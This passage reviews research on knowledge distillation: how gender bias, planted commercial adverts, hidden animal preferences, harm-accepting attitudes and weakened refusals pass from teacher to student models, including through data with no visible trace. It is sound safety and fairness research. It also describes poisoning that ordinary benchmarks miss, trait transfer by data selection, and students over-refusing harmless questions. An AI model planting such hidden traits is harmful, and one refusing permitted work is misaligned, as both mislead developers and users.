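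A student can become biased by copying its teacher. If the teacher continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time, soft targets train the student towards the same 90%. A small student may also rely more on common associations than its teacher does. If a sentence mentions the nurse's beard, a large model can use that to choose "he", while a small student may have learned only the association between nurses and "she". The training text can also change a student's biases. A chatbot that has learned to disagree with stereotypes may stop doing so after training on thousands of maths solutions, even if an unbiased teacher wrote them.

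The controls from the trick-question example can separate these routes. Swapping in a different teacher tests for copying, comparing with a control student of the same size tests for the effect of size, and using another teacher's answers to the same prompts tests for the effect of the training text.

### Gender associations in DistilBERT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words, and DistilBERT is its student, with half as many layers. Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay reported in 2021 that distillation made such models more biased. *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines the cause.

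They used the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT). A model turns simple sentences such as "This is a [word]" into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the test compares their directions by cosine similarity. For a sentence w with a gendered word, and two sets of sentences A (about careers) and B (about family), the calculation is:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

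SEAT score = (average s for male words − average s for female words) / standard deviation of s

A score of zero means male and female words are equally tied to careers. Other versions of the test compare maths with arts and science with arts.

Ahn and colleagues first varied the number of layers in the student. Students with fewer layers had higher average bias scores (a correlation of −0.82). They then kept the size fixed and changed the loss, which in DistilBERT has three terms. One trains the student to match BERT's probabilities, one to match the direction of BERT's output embeddings, and one to predict missing words from the original text. The table compares the standard student with one trained without BERT's probabilities and with two attempted remedies. Lower scores mean less bias.

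| SEAT test | Standard distillation | Without BERT's probabilities | Teacher with reduced bias | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career/family, names | 1.236 | 1.093 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Career/family, pronouns | 0.499 | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.062 |
| Maths/arts, names | 1.428 | 0.139 | 1.192 | 1.218 |
| Maths/arts, pronouns | 0.907 | 1.153 | 0.509 | 0.447 |
| Science/arts, names | 1.347 | 0.653 | 1.292 | 1.211 |
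| Science/arts, pronouns | 0.534 | 0.852 | 0.838 | 0.310 |
| Published average | 0.992 | 0.670 | 0.836 | 0.738 |

Removing BERT's probabilities lowered the average from 0.992 to 0.670, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that the teacher-matching loss and the student's small size both contribute to the bias. Removing the probabilities also lowered the student's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 76.7 to 75.2.

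The evidence for the loss is weaker than the averages suggest. The six scores without BERT's probabilities average 0.697, not 0.670, and nearly three quarters of the fall comes from the test that links names with maths or arts. On two of the three pronoun tests, the student without BERT's probabilities was more biased. That student still matched BERT's embeddings, so it isn't a control without the teacher's influence.

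The remedy, mixup, is used whenever the text contains a word from a list of ten pairs such as "she" and "he". It blends the student's input embeddings for the two words in a random proportion, and blends the teacher's logits in the same proportion. This keeps the student from learning a separate set of associations for each gender. The average bias score fell to 0.738 and GLUE stayed at 76.7. Without mixup, changing only the teacher to one with less gender bias lowered the average to 0.836, which is evidence that the student copies bias from its teacher. Blending the teacher's output embeddings alone made the score slightly worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

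*FairDistillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) also changed the teacher's signal to the student, by applying probabilistic rules during distillation. This reduced gender stereotypes but slightly lowered performance on some downstream tasks. Delobelle and Berendt attribute most of that drop to distillation itself.

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) found that gender bias was spread across the attention heads, the units that relate words to one another, and more evenly in DistilBERT than in BERT. They could not trace it to a particular layer of BERT. The bias would be easier to remove if it sat in one part of the network.

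### Uneven effects across classes and groups

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, included the control that the DistilBERT study lacked, a student of the same size trained only on labels. They trained five models of each kind from different random starts. For distillation they set α = 0.8, which put most of the weight on matching the teacher. On image datasets with equally common classes, they tested whether distillation changed accuracy on individual classes more than it changed overall accuracy.

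The answer depended on the temperature. These are the results for a ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-50 teacher on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

| Temperature | Classes that differ from the control student | Classes that differ from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 |

They tested each class separately at the 5% level, so chance alone would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes. The 77 flagged classes are not far above that, but 408 is. At temperature 10 the student had largely copied the teacher's pattern of strong and weak classes, while its overall accuracy was about two points above the control's. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a higher temperature weakened transfer in their letter-prediction model. The results may differ because the teachers do. When an image classifier is nearly certain of every training image, its output contains little information about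 the other classes until a higher temperature flattens it.

To test for social bias, and not only weakness on particular classes of photographs, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also used three datasets whose examples fall into groups. With CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiles in younger and older people. With HateXplain, a set of social-media posts, it was to detect toxicity in posts that do and do not mention gender or race. Trifeature contains artificial images of shapes, with colour standing in for the group.

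Equalised odds difference (EOD) measures how much a model's error rates differ between groups. Each group has two rates, the share of true cases that the model catches and the share of false cases that it wrongly flags. EOD is the largest gap between groups on either rate. If a detector flags 9% of harmless posts that mention race and 5% of other harmless posts, the EOD is at least 4 percentage points, the unit used in the table.

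| Task and group | Teacher | Control student | Distilled, τ = 1 | Distilled, τ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
| Toxic posts, by race | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |
| Shapes, by colour | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.67 | 1.08 |

Distilled students were fairer than the control in every row of the table, and more so at the higher temperature. The benefit broke down at temperatures of 20 to 40, because the teacher's output was then almost uniform and carried little information.

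In every row the teacher was also fairer than the control. The student may have become fairer by copying a fairer teacher. If so, a less fair teacher would make it less fair. The evidence therefore shows only that distillation improved fairness when the teacher was fairer than the small model would have been alone and the temperature was between about 2 and 10.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also report that some students became fairer than their teachers. Part of this comes from a second measure, demographic parity difference (DPD), which is the gap between groups in how often the model gives a positive answer, right or wrong. The ideal is zero. The Trifeature teacher classified every image correctly but still had a DPD of 3.64, because the shapes were not spread evenly over the colours. A student can improve on a perfect classifier's DPD only by making mistakes, and the student at temperature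 10, which had a DPD of 3.10, misclassified 7.2% of images.

### Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Those students are small classifiers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including four students that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 and released in early 2025. Three belong to the Qwen family and one to Llama. The researchers compared each student with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size, meaning one that its developer had trained to follow requests.

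In the stereotype test, each model received about 3,460 prompts that state a view about a group and ask whether the model agrees. Another language model judged whether the answers endorsed a stereotype. Benign prompts came with neutral instructions. Untargeted prompts told the model to ignore content rules and human morals, and targeted prompts added that it hated a particular group. On average, the distilled students gave stereotyped answers to 10.50% of benign prompts, compared with 4.91% for the instruction-tuned models. On untargeted prompts, the averages were 8.75% for the students and 1.82% for the instruction-tuned models.

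The results for each model show where the rise came from. Each cell lists the instruction-tuned model's figure, then the distilled student's.

| Size and family | Stereotypes, benign | Stereotypes, untargeted | Stereotypes, targeted | Toxicity score, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 16% → 39% | 6% → 25% | 5% → 23% | 11.9% → 23.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2% → 2% | 0% → 4% | 1% → 2% | 32.6% → 15.7% |
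| Llama, 8 billion | 0% → 1% | 1% → 2% | 79% → 22% | 8.1% → 19.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0% → 0% | 0% → 4% | 65% → 54% | 27.4% → 22.4% |
| Average of the four | 4.5% → 10.5% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 37.5% → 25.3% | 20.0% → 20.3% |

Almost all of the increase on benign prompts came from the smallest student. On untargeted prompts, all four students gave more stereotyped answers, but the rise was 4 points or less in the three larger ones. On targeted prompts, the average fell by about a third, mostly because of the Llama student.

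The published baselines differ slightly from the averages in the table because they include instruction-tuned models with no distilled counterpart. The students' published toxicity score is 20.28% on benign prompts, against a baseline of 17.72%, and 13.77% when the instructions forbade toxic content, against a baseline of 13.46%. Compared with only the four matching models, the students score nearly the same on benign prompts and lower when toxic content was forbidden (13.8% against 15.6%). The average on benign prompts barely changes because toxicity rose sharply in two of the four models and fell in the other two.

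Kini and colleagues also put the personal details of five people in a prompt and then asked for one of them. The students revealed the detail in 81.47% of cases, against 86.30% for the instruction-tuned models. When the prompt included examples of refusing such requests, the rates were 5.12% for the students and 22.36% for the instruction-tuned models. When it included examples of answering them, the rates were 49.70% and 96.53%. The students revealed less in all three settings, but they also declined to answer 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.52% for the baseline, so some of the better privacy may come from a general tendency to refuse.

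Kini and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have passed on or amplified biased associations, but their design can't separate the teacher's influence from that of reasoning training. They didn't test R1 itself, so their data can't show whether the students are more or less biased than their teacher. They also didn't test a student trained in the same way on another teacher's reasoning. A partial comparison is possible with s1.1-1.5B, a Qwen model of the smallest size that was trained on a curated set of reasoning traces. It gave stereotyped answers to 15.6% of benign prompts, about the same as the instruction-tuned model, but to 15.2% of untargeted prompts, compared with 6% for the instruction-tuned model. Some of the rise may therefore come with reasoning training in general.

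The baselines are also not the models that DeepSeek started from. DeepSeek built the two smaller Qwen students from versions specialised in mathematics, and the other two from base models without instruction tuning. Part of the difference may therefore exist because the students never received training against stereotypes, not because distillation added bias.

### A bias planted in the teacher

Researchers can avoid this problem by putting a known bias into the teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and distilled it into a 2-billion-parameter one. In the main experiments, the planted behaviour was recommending an invented shop called Gibble. This bias is commercial, not social, but it is easy to count, and models distilled from a clean teacher never showed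 it.

In one version, the teacher advertised the shop across many tasks, and in another only when summarising product reviews. The table shows the share of answers containing the advert, averaged over three runs, with the spread between runs in brackets.

| Tasks | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Many-task version: tasks in the transfer set | 69.2% (± 5.2) | 73.6% (± 4.0) |
| Many-task version: 50 tasks new to both models | 5.6% (± 2.8) | 33.4% (± 6.1) |
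| Single-task version: review summaries | 69.4% (± 9.8) | 76.9% (± 7.2) |
| Single-task version: other tasks | 0% | 0% |

The student clearly inherited the bias. On tasks in the transfer set, its rate was only 4 to 8 points above the teacher's, which is within the spread between runs, so it is safer to say the bias was copied than amplified. On new tasks, however, the student advertised six times as often as its teacher.

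Chaudhari and colleagues explain this as generalisation. The teacher's answers contained the advert across many tasks, so the student learned to add it to answers in general. A student that saw the advert only in review summaries never used it elsewhere, which fits this explanation. The difference in training data probably matters too, since about seven in ten of the student's training answers contained the advert, compared with a small minority of the teacher's training examples.

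Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text showed the bias up to 4 points more often. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions was about the same with and without the planted bias, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed it. Anyone who read the training text could see the advert, but a teacher can also pass on some traits that are not visible in the text.

### When is "amplified" the right word?

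Whether distillation appears to amplify or reduce bias depends on the comparison. In Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's toxic-post detectors, the student's gap between posts that mention gender and posts that don't was 4.35 points at temperature 1, 2.7 times the teacher's 1.63. A control student of the same size, trained without distillation, had a gap of 4.79 points. Replacing the teacher with the distilled student would therefore increase bias, but distillation still produced a slightly less biased small model than training without it.

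Saying that distillation amplified a bias should therefore mean that the student is more biased than both its teacher and a control student trained without that teacher's signal. The planted advert meets this standard on new tasks, where its rate was 33.4% for the student, 5.6% for the teacher and zero for the student of a clean teacher. For the DeepSeek students, the evidence supports only the claim that they are more stereotyped than instruction-tuned models of the same size, and mainly for the smallest student.

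Ratios can exaggerate the growth of a bias when the teacher rarely shows it. Chaudhari and colleagues report that, across their experiments, the planted bias appeared 6 to 29.2 times as often in the student as in the teacher on new tasks. The highest ratio is possible only if the teacher showed the bias in less than 3.5% of its answers. Readers also need the increase in percentage points to judge how many more people would encounter the bias.

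The choice of test can even reverse the result. Distillation made BERT's gender bias worse on the embedding test, but it seemed to reduce the bias of two models, including BERT, on *DiFair* (2023), a benchmark that asks models to fill in gendered words. *DiFair* also contains sentences where the context makes the gender clear, and the distilled models' scores on these fell by more than 25%. The models probably seemed less biased because they had become worse at filling in words altogether. They gave "he" and "she" lower probabilities, which made the difference between the two smaller.

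Reducing a distilled model's bias on one measure may not reduce it on others. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, 2022) distilled the text generator GPT-2 while adjusting the teacher's probabilities and adding training sentences with the genders swapped. The students showed much less gender disparity when writing about professions, with a minor loss in quality, but neither their embeddings nor the classifiers built on them became fairer.

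## Can a trait pass through training data that never mentions it?

Some traits, unlike the planted shop advert, leave no visible sign in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case in *Nature* in April 2026. Their teacher preferred a particular animal and generated only lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer the same animal. They used the term subliminal learning for the transfer of a teacher's trait through training data that has no visible connection with it.

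### The number-sequence experiment

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It has five steps:

1. The researchers take a reference model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and turn it into a teacher with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each request. The prompt tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
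2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and collect 30,000 replies.
3. They discard replies that contain anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model on these replies, without the system prompt.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings, and count how often it names the owl.

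A control student gets the same training, but on numbers the reference model generated without the system prompt, which shows the effect of training on numbers alone. As a second control, Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved other animals. This control serves the same purpose as teacher B in the trick-question example.

The number lists contain almost no detectable sign of the teacher's trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

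Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of transfer through code and reasoning traces, and from teachers that had acquired the preference by fine-tuning. They also used a misaligned teacher, one that behaves harmfully against its developer's intentions. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese-language summary of the paper, students trained on this teacher's numbers also produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Nature Asia also reports the researchers' caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

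### Why imitation on unrelated inputs can carry the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how a trait can pass through unrelated data. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that reduces a loss L, where a low L means a strong liking for owls. If the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any input, even one unrelated to owls, that step cannot increase L, to a first approximation.

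The derivation is short if the student minimises squared error. Let f(θ, x) be the model's output and J its Jacobian at θ₀, a table of how much a slight change in each weight changes each output.

Teacher's step: d = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

Resulting change in the teacher's output on x: about J d

Student's loss: ½ ‖f(θ, x) − f(θ₀ + d, x)‖²

Student's step: s = η Jᵀ J d

Change in the student's L: ∇L(θ₀) · s = −(η/ε) ‖J d‖² ≤ 0

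ε and η are the sizes of the two steps. The last quantity is the negative of a square, so it can't be positive for any x. Language models match probabilities instead of raw outputs, but the argument is nearly the same. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive the student's first step for a KL loss as F d in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how strongly each possible change to the model alters its predictions, and the resulting step again either agrees with the teacher's or is neutral.

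An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how a trait can pass through training data that never mentions it. Both weights start at zero, the model's preference for owls equals a, and its output on a number prompt equals 2a + b. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.2. A student with the same starting point is then trained only to match the 0.2. Gradient descent changes a twice as fast as b, because a affects the output twice as much, so the student ends at a = 0.08 and b = 0.04, with four-fifths of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student were a different model whose number output equals b − a, matching the teacher would take it to a = −0.1 and b = 0.1, and its preference for owls would fall.

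Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, showed the effect in a small conventional network as well as in simulated quantum ones. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it six extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only those six outputs, on images of random noise. It still learned to recognise digits almost as well as its teacher.

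### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, which is zero if the teacher's new trait doesn't affect the outputs that the student imitates. Zhang and Chen tested this by teaching a network to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then training students to imitate it only on handwritten digits. A narrow fully connected student picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion, with a standard error of 16 percentage points, while two convolutional students (the usual design for images) picked up essentially none. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that transfer also weakens when the student matches only a few outputs of a network with a wide last hidden layer.

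It also covers only one step from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same agreement at the weights the student reaches later. In Zhang and Chen's digit experiments, students first improved and then got worse as the teacher moved further from the start.

The theorem doesn't cover two features of the owl experiment. First, a teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt hasn't changed its weights, so it has taken no training step for the student to follow. Second, developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent, which the theorem assumes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that plain gradient descent didn't transfer animal preferences at all, even when the student fitted the numbers about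 as well as it did with Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam did transfer them, because it scales each weight's update separately, which keeps a few very large gradients from obscuring the weak signal. Another group reports transfer with tuned plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate that result. The theorem makes transfer plausible but doesn't predict when it will happen in a language model.

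### Where the signal sits

Zur and colleagues proposed that the trait passes through pairs of tokens that a model has accidentally tied together, so that raising the probability of a particular number also raises that of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues then showed that transfer survives when the training data contains none of these tied tokens. They traced it to divergence tokens, which occur where two teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. At most positions, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same digit, so the student can't learn from those positions which teacher wrote the list.

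Divergence tokens show where the signal is. Blank and colleagues use a steering vector to explain how a student turns that signal into a liking for owls. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They measured how the system prompt shifted the teacher's activations on average and how fine-tuning shifted the student's, and found that the two shifts pointed in similar directions. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the corresponding shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

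This account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired a preference for those whose vector could push an untrained model towards them (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had an effect.

The system prompt's vector changes what the model says about animals and, as a side effect, slightly changes its choice of digits. Filtering removes mentions of animals but leaves the side effect, and a copy of the same model can recover the whole vector from it. Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026) tested whether such side effects are accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the result as both teacher and student. The noise should disrupt any meaningful link between owls and particular numbers, but it made transfer 1.9 times stronger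 in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This supports the idea that the link is an accident of each model's weights.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the steering vector. They found one in students whose teachers had been steered with a vector, but not in students whose teachers had been given a system prompt, although both groups of students acquired the preference. Hadley and Gultepe may have missed it because they looked for a vector derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues looked for the shift that the system prompt itself caused. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to fit a single vector to the numbers from prompted teachers, and the difference in which vector they looked for wouldn't explain that.

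Aden-Ali and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which applies even when no teacher wrote the data. It rests on log-linearity, the approximation that the log-probability of an answer is a linear function of features of the system prompt. Under this approximation, a given prompt makes each answer slightly more or less likely, and training on many answers that it makes more likely moves a student towards the behaviour the prompt produces. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the resulting method, which scores existing examples by how well they agree with a prompted model and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Students trained on these examples acquire the prompt's trait although no example mentions it, so a developer could transfer a trait just by choosing which data to keep.

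### Why does it take so much data?

Published demonstrations of this transfer typically need tens of thousands of examples. Chen and colleagues asked whether a small dataset lacks information about the trait or contains too much noise. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its activations, so they could compare that vector with the one the student learned. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists. A student trained only on the sampled numbers recovered it much less accurately, even with tens of thousands of lists.

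The cause is the matrix F. The student's first step points towards F d, which exaggerates the parts of the trait that affect numbers strongly and shrinks the rest. Repeated steps gradually correct this. If a part of the trait affects the outputs with strength λ, then after k steps of size η the student has recovered a share of it equal to

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

With ηλ = 0.1, a hundred steps recover nearly everything, but with ηλ = 0.001 they recover only about 10%. Longer training also recovers the parts with small λ, but with hard targets, which give one sampled number instead of all the probabilities, it magnifies the random error from sampling. With N training tokens, the variance of that error ends up proportional to 1/(λN), so a part of the trait with a hundredth of the λ needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach the same variance.

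Fresh samples from the same prompts helped as much as new prompts did, which also suggests that noise was the problem. The student in this experiment learned only a vector, so a student that changes thousands or millions of weights might need more data. Still, a small transfer set may not be safe when distilling from full probabilities.

### What held and what failed in the 2026 reproduction

Researchers can no longer fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models behind the main results of Cloud and colleagues, so van der Weijden and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B, with five training runs for each trait. They reproduced the original result with Qwen, using animals as the traits and numbers as the training data. They then added actors and politicians as traits, and chess moves as training data.

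The largest effect was for Trump, whom the Qwen student of a Trump-loving teacher named in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any trait or task. Preferences passed less strongly through chess moves than through numbers, though the filter checked only the moves' notation, and many of them were probably illegal. Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

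The reproduction lacks a comparison with students whose teachers loved other animals. About 99% of the control's replies to the animal questions were proper answers, compared with about 50% for the trained Qwen students. The students' other replies were off-format or abruptly stated the preference, so a rise in one animal's count came with some general disruption.

Transfer became stronger as the numbers got shorter. The researchers had expected single-digit numbers to transmit less of the trait than three-digit ones, because they leave the teacher fewer choices.

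Ministral's result may not mean it is immune. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had no effect on the corresponding student, so the information was in the data but the student had not learned it. When they changed the training, for example by updating only the weights that turn tokens into vectors, models that had shown no effect began to show one. By contrast, Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in three language models when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

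Measuring only the teacher's own trait can also miss what the student learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals, then measured how much the student's preference for each one increased. A student whose teacher loved emerald sometimes shifted more towards green than towards emerald. In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite. Random gains would produce this result about 97% of the time, so the transfer is real but imprecise.

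### Two teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

Number lists are unusual training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) instead used ordinary distillation data, consisting of correct, step-by-step answers to science and general-knowledge questions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios. The harm-accepting version learned to pursue a goal despite a risk to people, and the harm-avoiding version learned to give up the goal.

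ManagerBench puts a model in charge of an operation and gives it choices, such as whether a delivery company should halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance, the share of these cases in which the model chooses the safe option, was 51% for the original Qwen3-32B, 25% for the harm-accepting version and 56% for the harm-avoiding one.

Tang and Yen started with 16,364 questions and kept only those that both versions, the original model and a fourth control version had all answered correctly at least once. The control had trained on material in the same format without any safety content, and its harm avoidance did not differ significantly from the original's. Such a control matters because the format alone can change a model's answers. In an earlier pilot, training on statements with short replies that agreed or disagreed, with no safety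 content, raised the rate of harm-accepting answers from 47% to 65% when the model answered without reasoning first. Tang and Yen then replaced that format with the scenarios.

They then trained small students from other model lines on the answers, none of which responded to a harmful request or contained a refusal. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 58.7% of cases, compared with 45.6% for the student of the unmodified teacher and 31.0% for the student of the harm-accepting teacher. The students differed by nearly as much as their teachers, and all of them improved on held-out exam questions.

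Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same text up to each position and compared their predictions to find out what carried the difference. The predictions differed at about 2% of positions, called divergence tokens, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Tang and Yen then retrained the students without those positions, and separately without an equal number of random ones.

| Student | Positions left out | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
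|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens closed 59% of the gap for Granite but only 29% for Qwen, where the student of the harm-accepting teacher hardly changed. Leaving out random tokens moved Granite's gap by 2.6 points, which is a rough guide to how much the results vary by chance. According to Tang and Yen, the same intervention had largely stopped the transfer in number lists. Full answers evidently carry the attitude in other places too, perhaps in their style or the order of their reasoning.

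Paraphrasing the teachers' answers didn't remove the harm-avoidance trait. Three untrained student models each paraphrased the answers, and three students then trained on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the unmodified teacher, by 3.7 to 26.5 points. The choice of paraphrasing model also affected the students' behaviour. When Ministral-8B did the paraphrasing, the Qwen student of the unmodified teacher lost 14.5 points of harm avoidance compared with the untrained model.

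The attitude also passed to students trained without any teacher-written text. In an on-policy experiment with reverse KL, students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions and the teachers only scored them. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 28.4% of cases, and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher did so in 35.8%. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%, respectively. These gaps are about a third as large as those from teacher-written answers. The Qwen student of the unmodified teacher scored 35.5%, so only the harm-accepting teacher made a difference for Qwen.

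Tang and Yen also tried to repair the students with later safety training. Fine-tuning on safe example answers reduced harm avoidance to 8% or less. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, raised it.

| Student | Teacher | Before safety training | After fine-tuning on safe answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 46% | 3% | 52% |
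| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31% | 3% | 39% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28% | 4% | 66% |

DPO more than halved the safety gap between the two Granite students but barely narrowed the gap between the Qwen students. After DPO, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher was safer than any student had been before it, so later training can affect safety more than the inherited attitude does, even if some of that attitude remains.

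The effect was weaker when the teachers came from another family. Tang and Yen built the same two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which differed by 27 points in harm avoidance, against 31 for the Qwen3 pair. The Ministral student followed the expected order, but with smaller differences. The Qwen student followed it only between the two modified teachers, and the Granite students hardly differed. The slightly smaller contrast between the teachers can't explain the weaker effect, and Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

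The students also didn't differ consistently in how often they complied with plainly harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The teachers hadn't differed significantly on those tests either, so there was little for the students to inherit. A teacher's attitude to risk can therefore pass to a student on its own, and a refusal benchmark can miss it.

### Teachers that no longer refuse

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B away from refusal to different degrees. They had these teachers answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained copies of the same models on the answers. Control students trained on the unsteered teachers' answers to the same prompts. They measured the jailbreak success rate on 100 test prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

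The transfer ratio is how far the student rises above the control student, divided by how far the teacher rises above its unsteered self. A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the teacher's rise, and a ratio of 1 means it inherited all of it.

| Model | Teacher's jailbreak success rate | Student's jailbreak success rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unsteered | 1% | 2% | – |
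| Llama-2 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, unsteered | 4% | 6% | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama students stayed close to the control until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen students became steadily less safe. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's original safety training resists the signal up to a point, but they didn't test this.

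In the control students, training on harmless answers did little damage by itself, although refusals can also weaken when the teacher has no such trait. The design lacks one control that Konig and colleagues recommend, a teacher steered just as strongly in a random direction. Without it, we cannot rule out that some of the loss came from training on the output of a disturbed model, whatever the disturbance. This concern is greatest for the Llama ratio of 0.32, where 19% of the teacher's test answers were garbled, and smallest for Qwen, which produced none. With 100 test prompts, the 60% for the last Qwen student could plausibly be anything from 50% to 69%.

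### When does transfer cross model families?

Number lists mostly don't pass a trait between different models. Blank and colleagues tested whether a steering vector from one model helped that model predict another model's trait-laden text. Vectors from Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 helped each model predict its own numbers, but OLMo-3 got worse at predicting Qwen2.5's numbers when steered with its own vector. If the link between a trait, such as liking owls, and certain digits is an accident of one model's weights, a model with different weights can't decode it.

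A trait can pass between unrelated models through text that has meaning. Tang and Yen's student models all had different starting weights from their teachers. They also cite work by Dang, Xie and Younis in which unsafe behaviour passed between families through cleaned-up records of an agent's actions. Hu and colleagues report that Draganov and colleagues similarly found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. An answer to a question about economics or medicine can be argued cautiously or recklessly, and any language model can learn that style, whereas a list of numbers can carry a trait only in a code that related models share. Choosing a teacher from another family should therefore help against hidden signals in narrow data, but it gives much less protection with general question-and-answer data.

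### Which mitigations helped?

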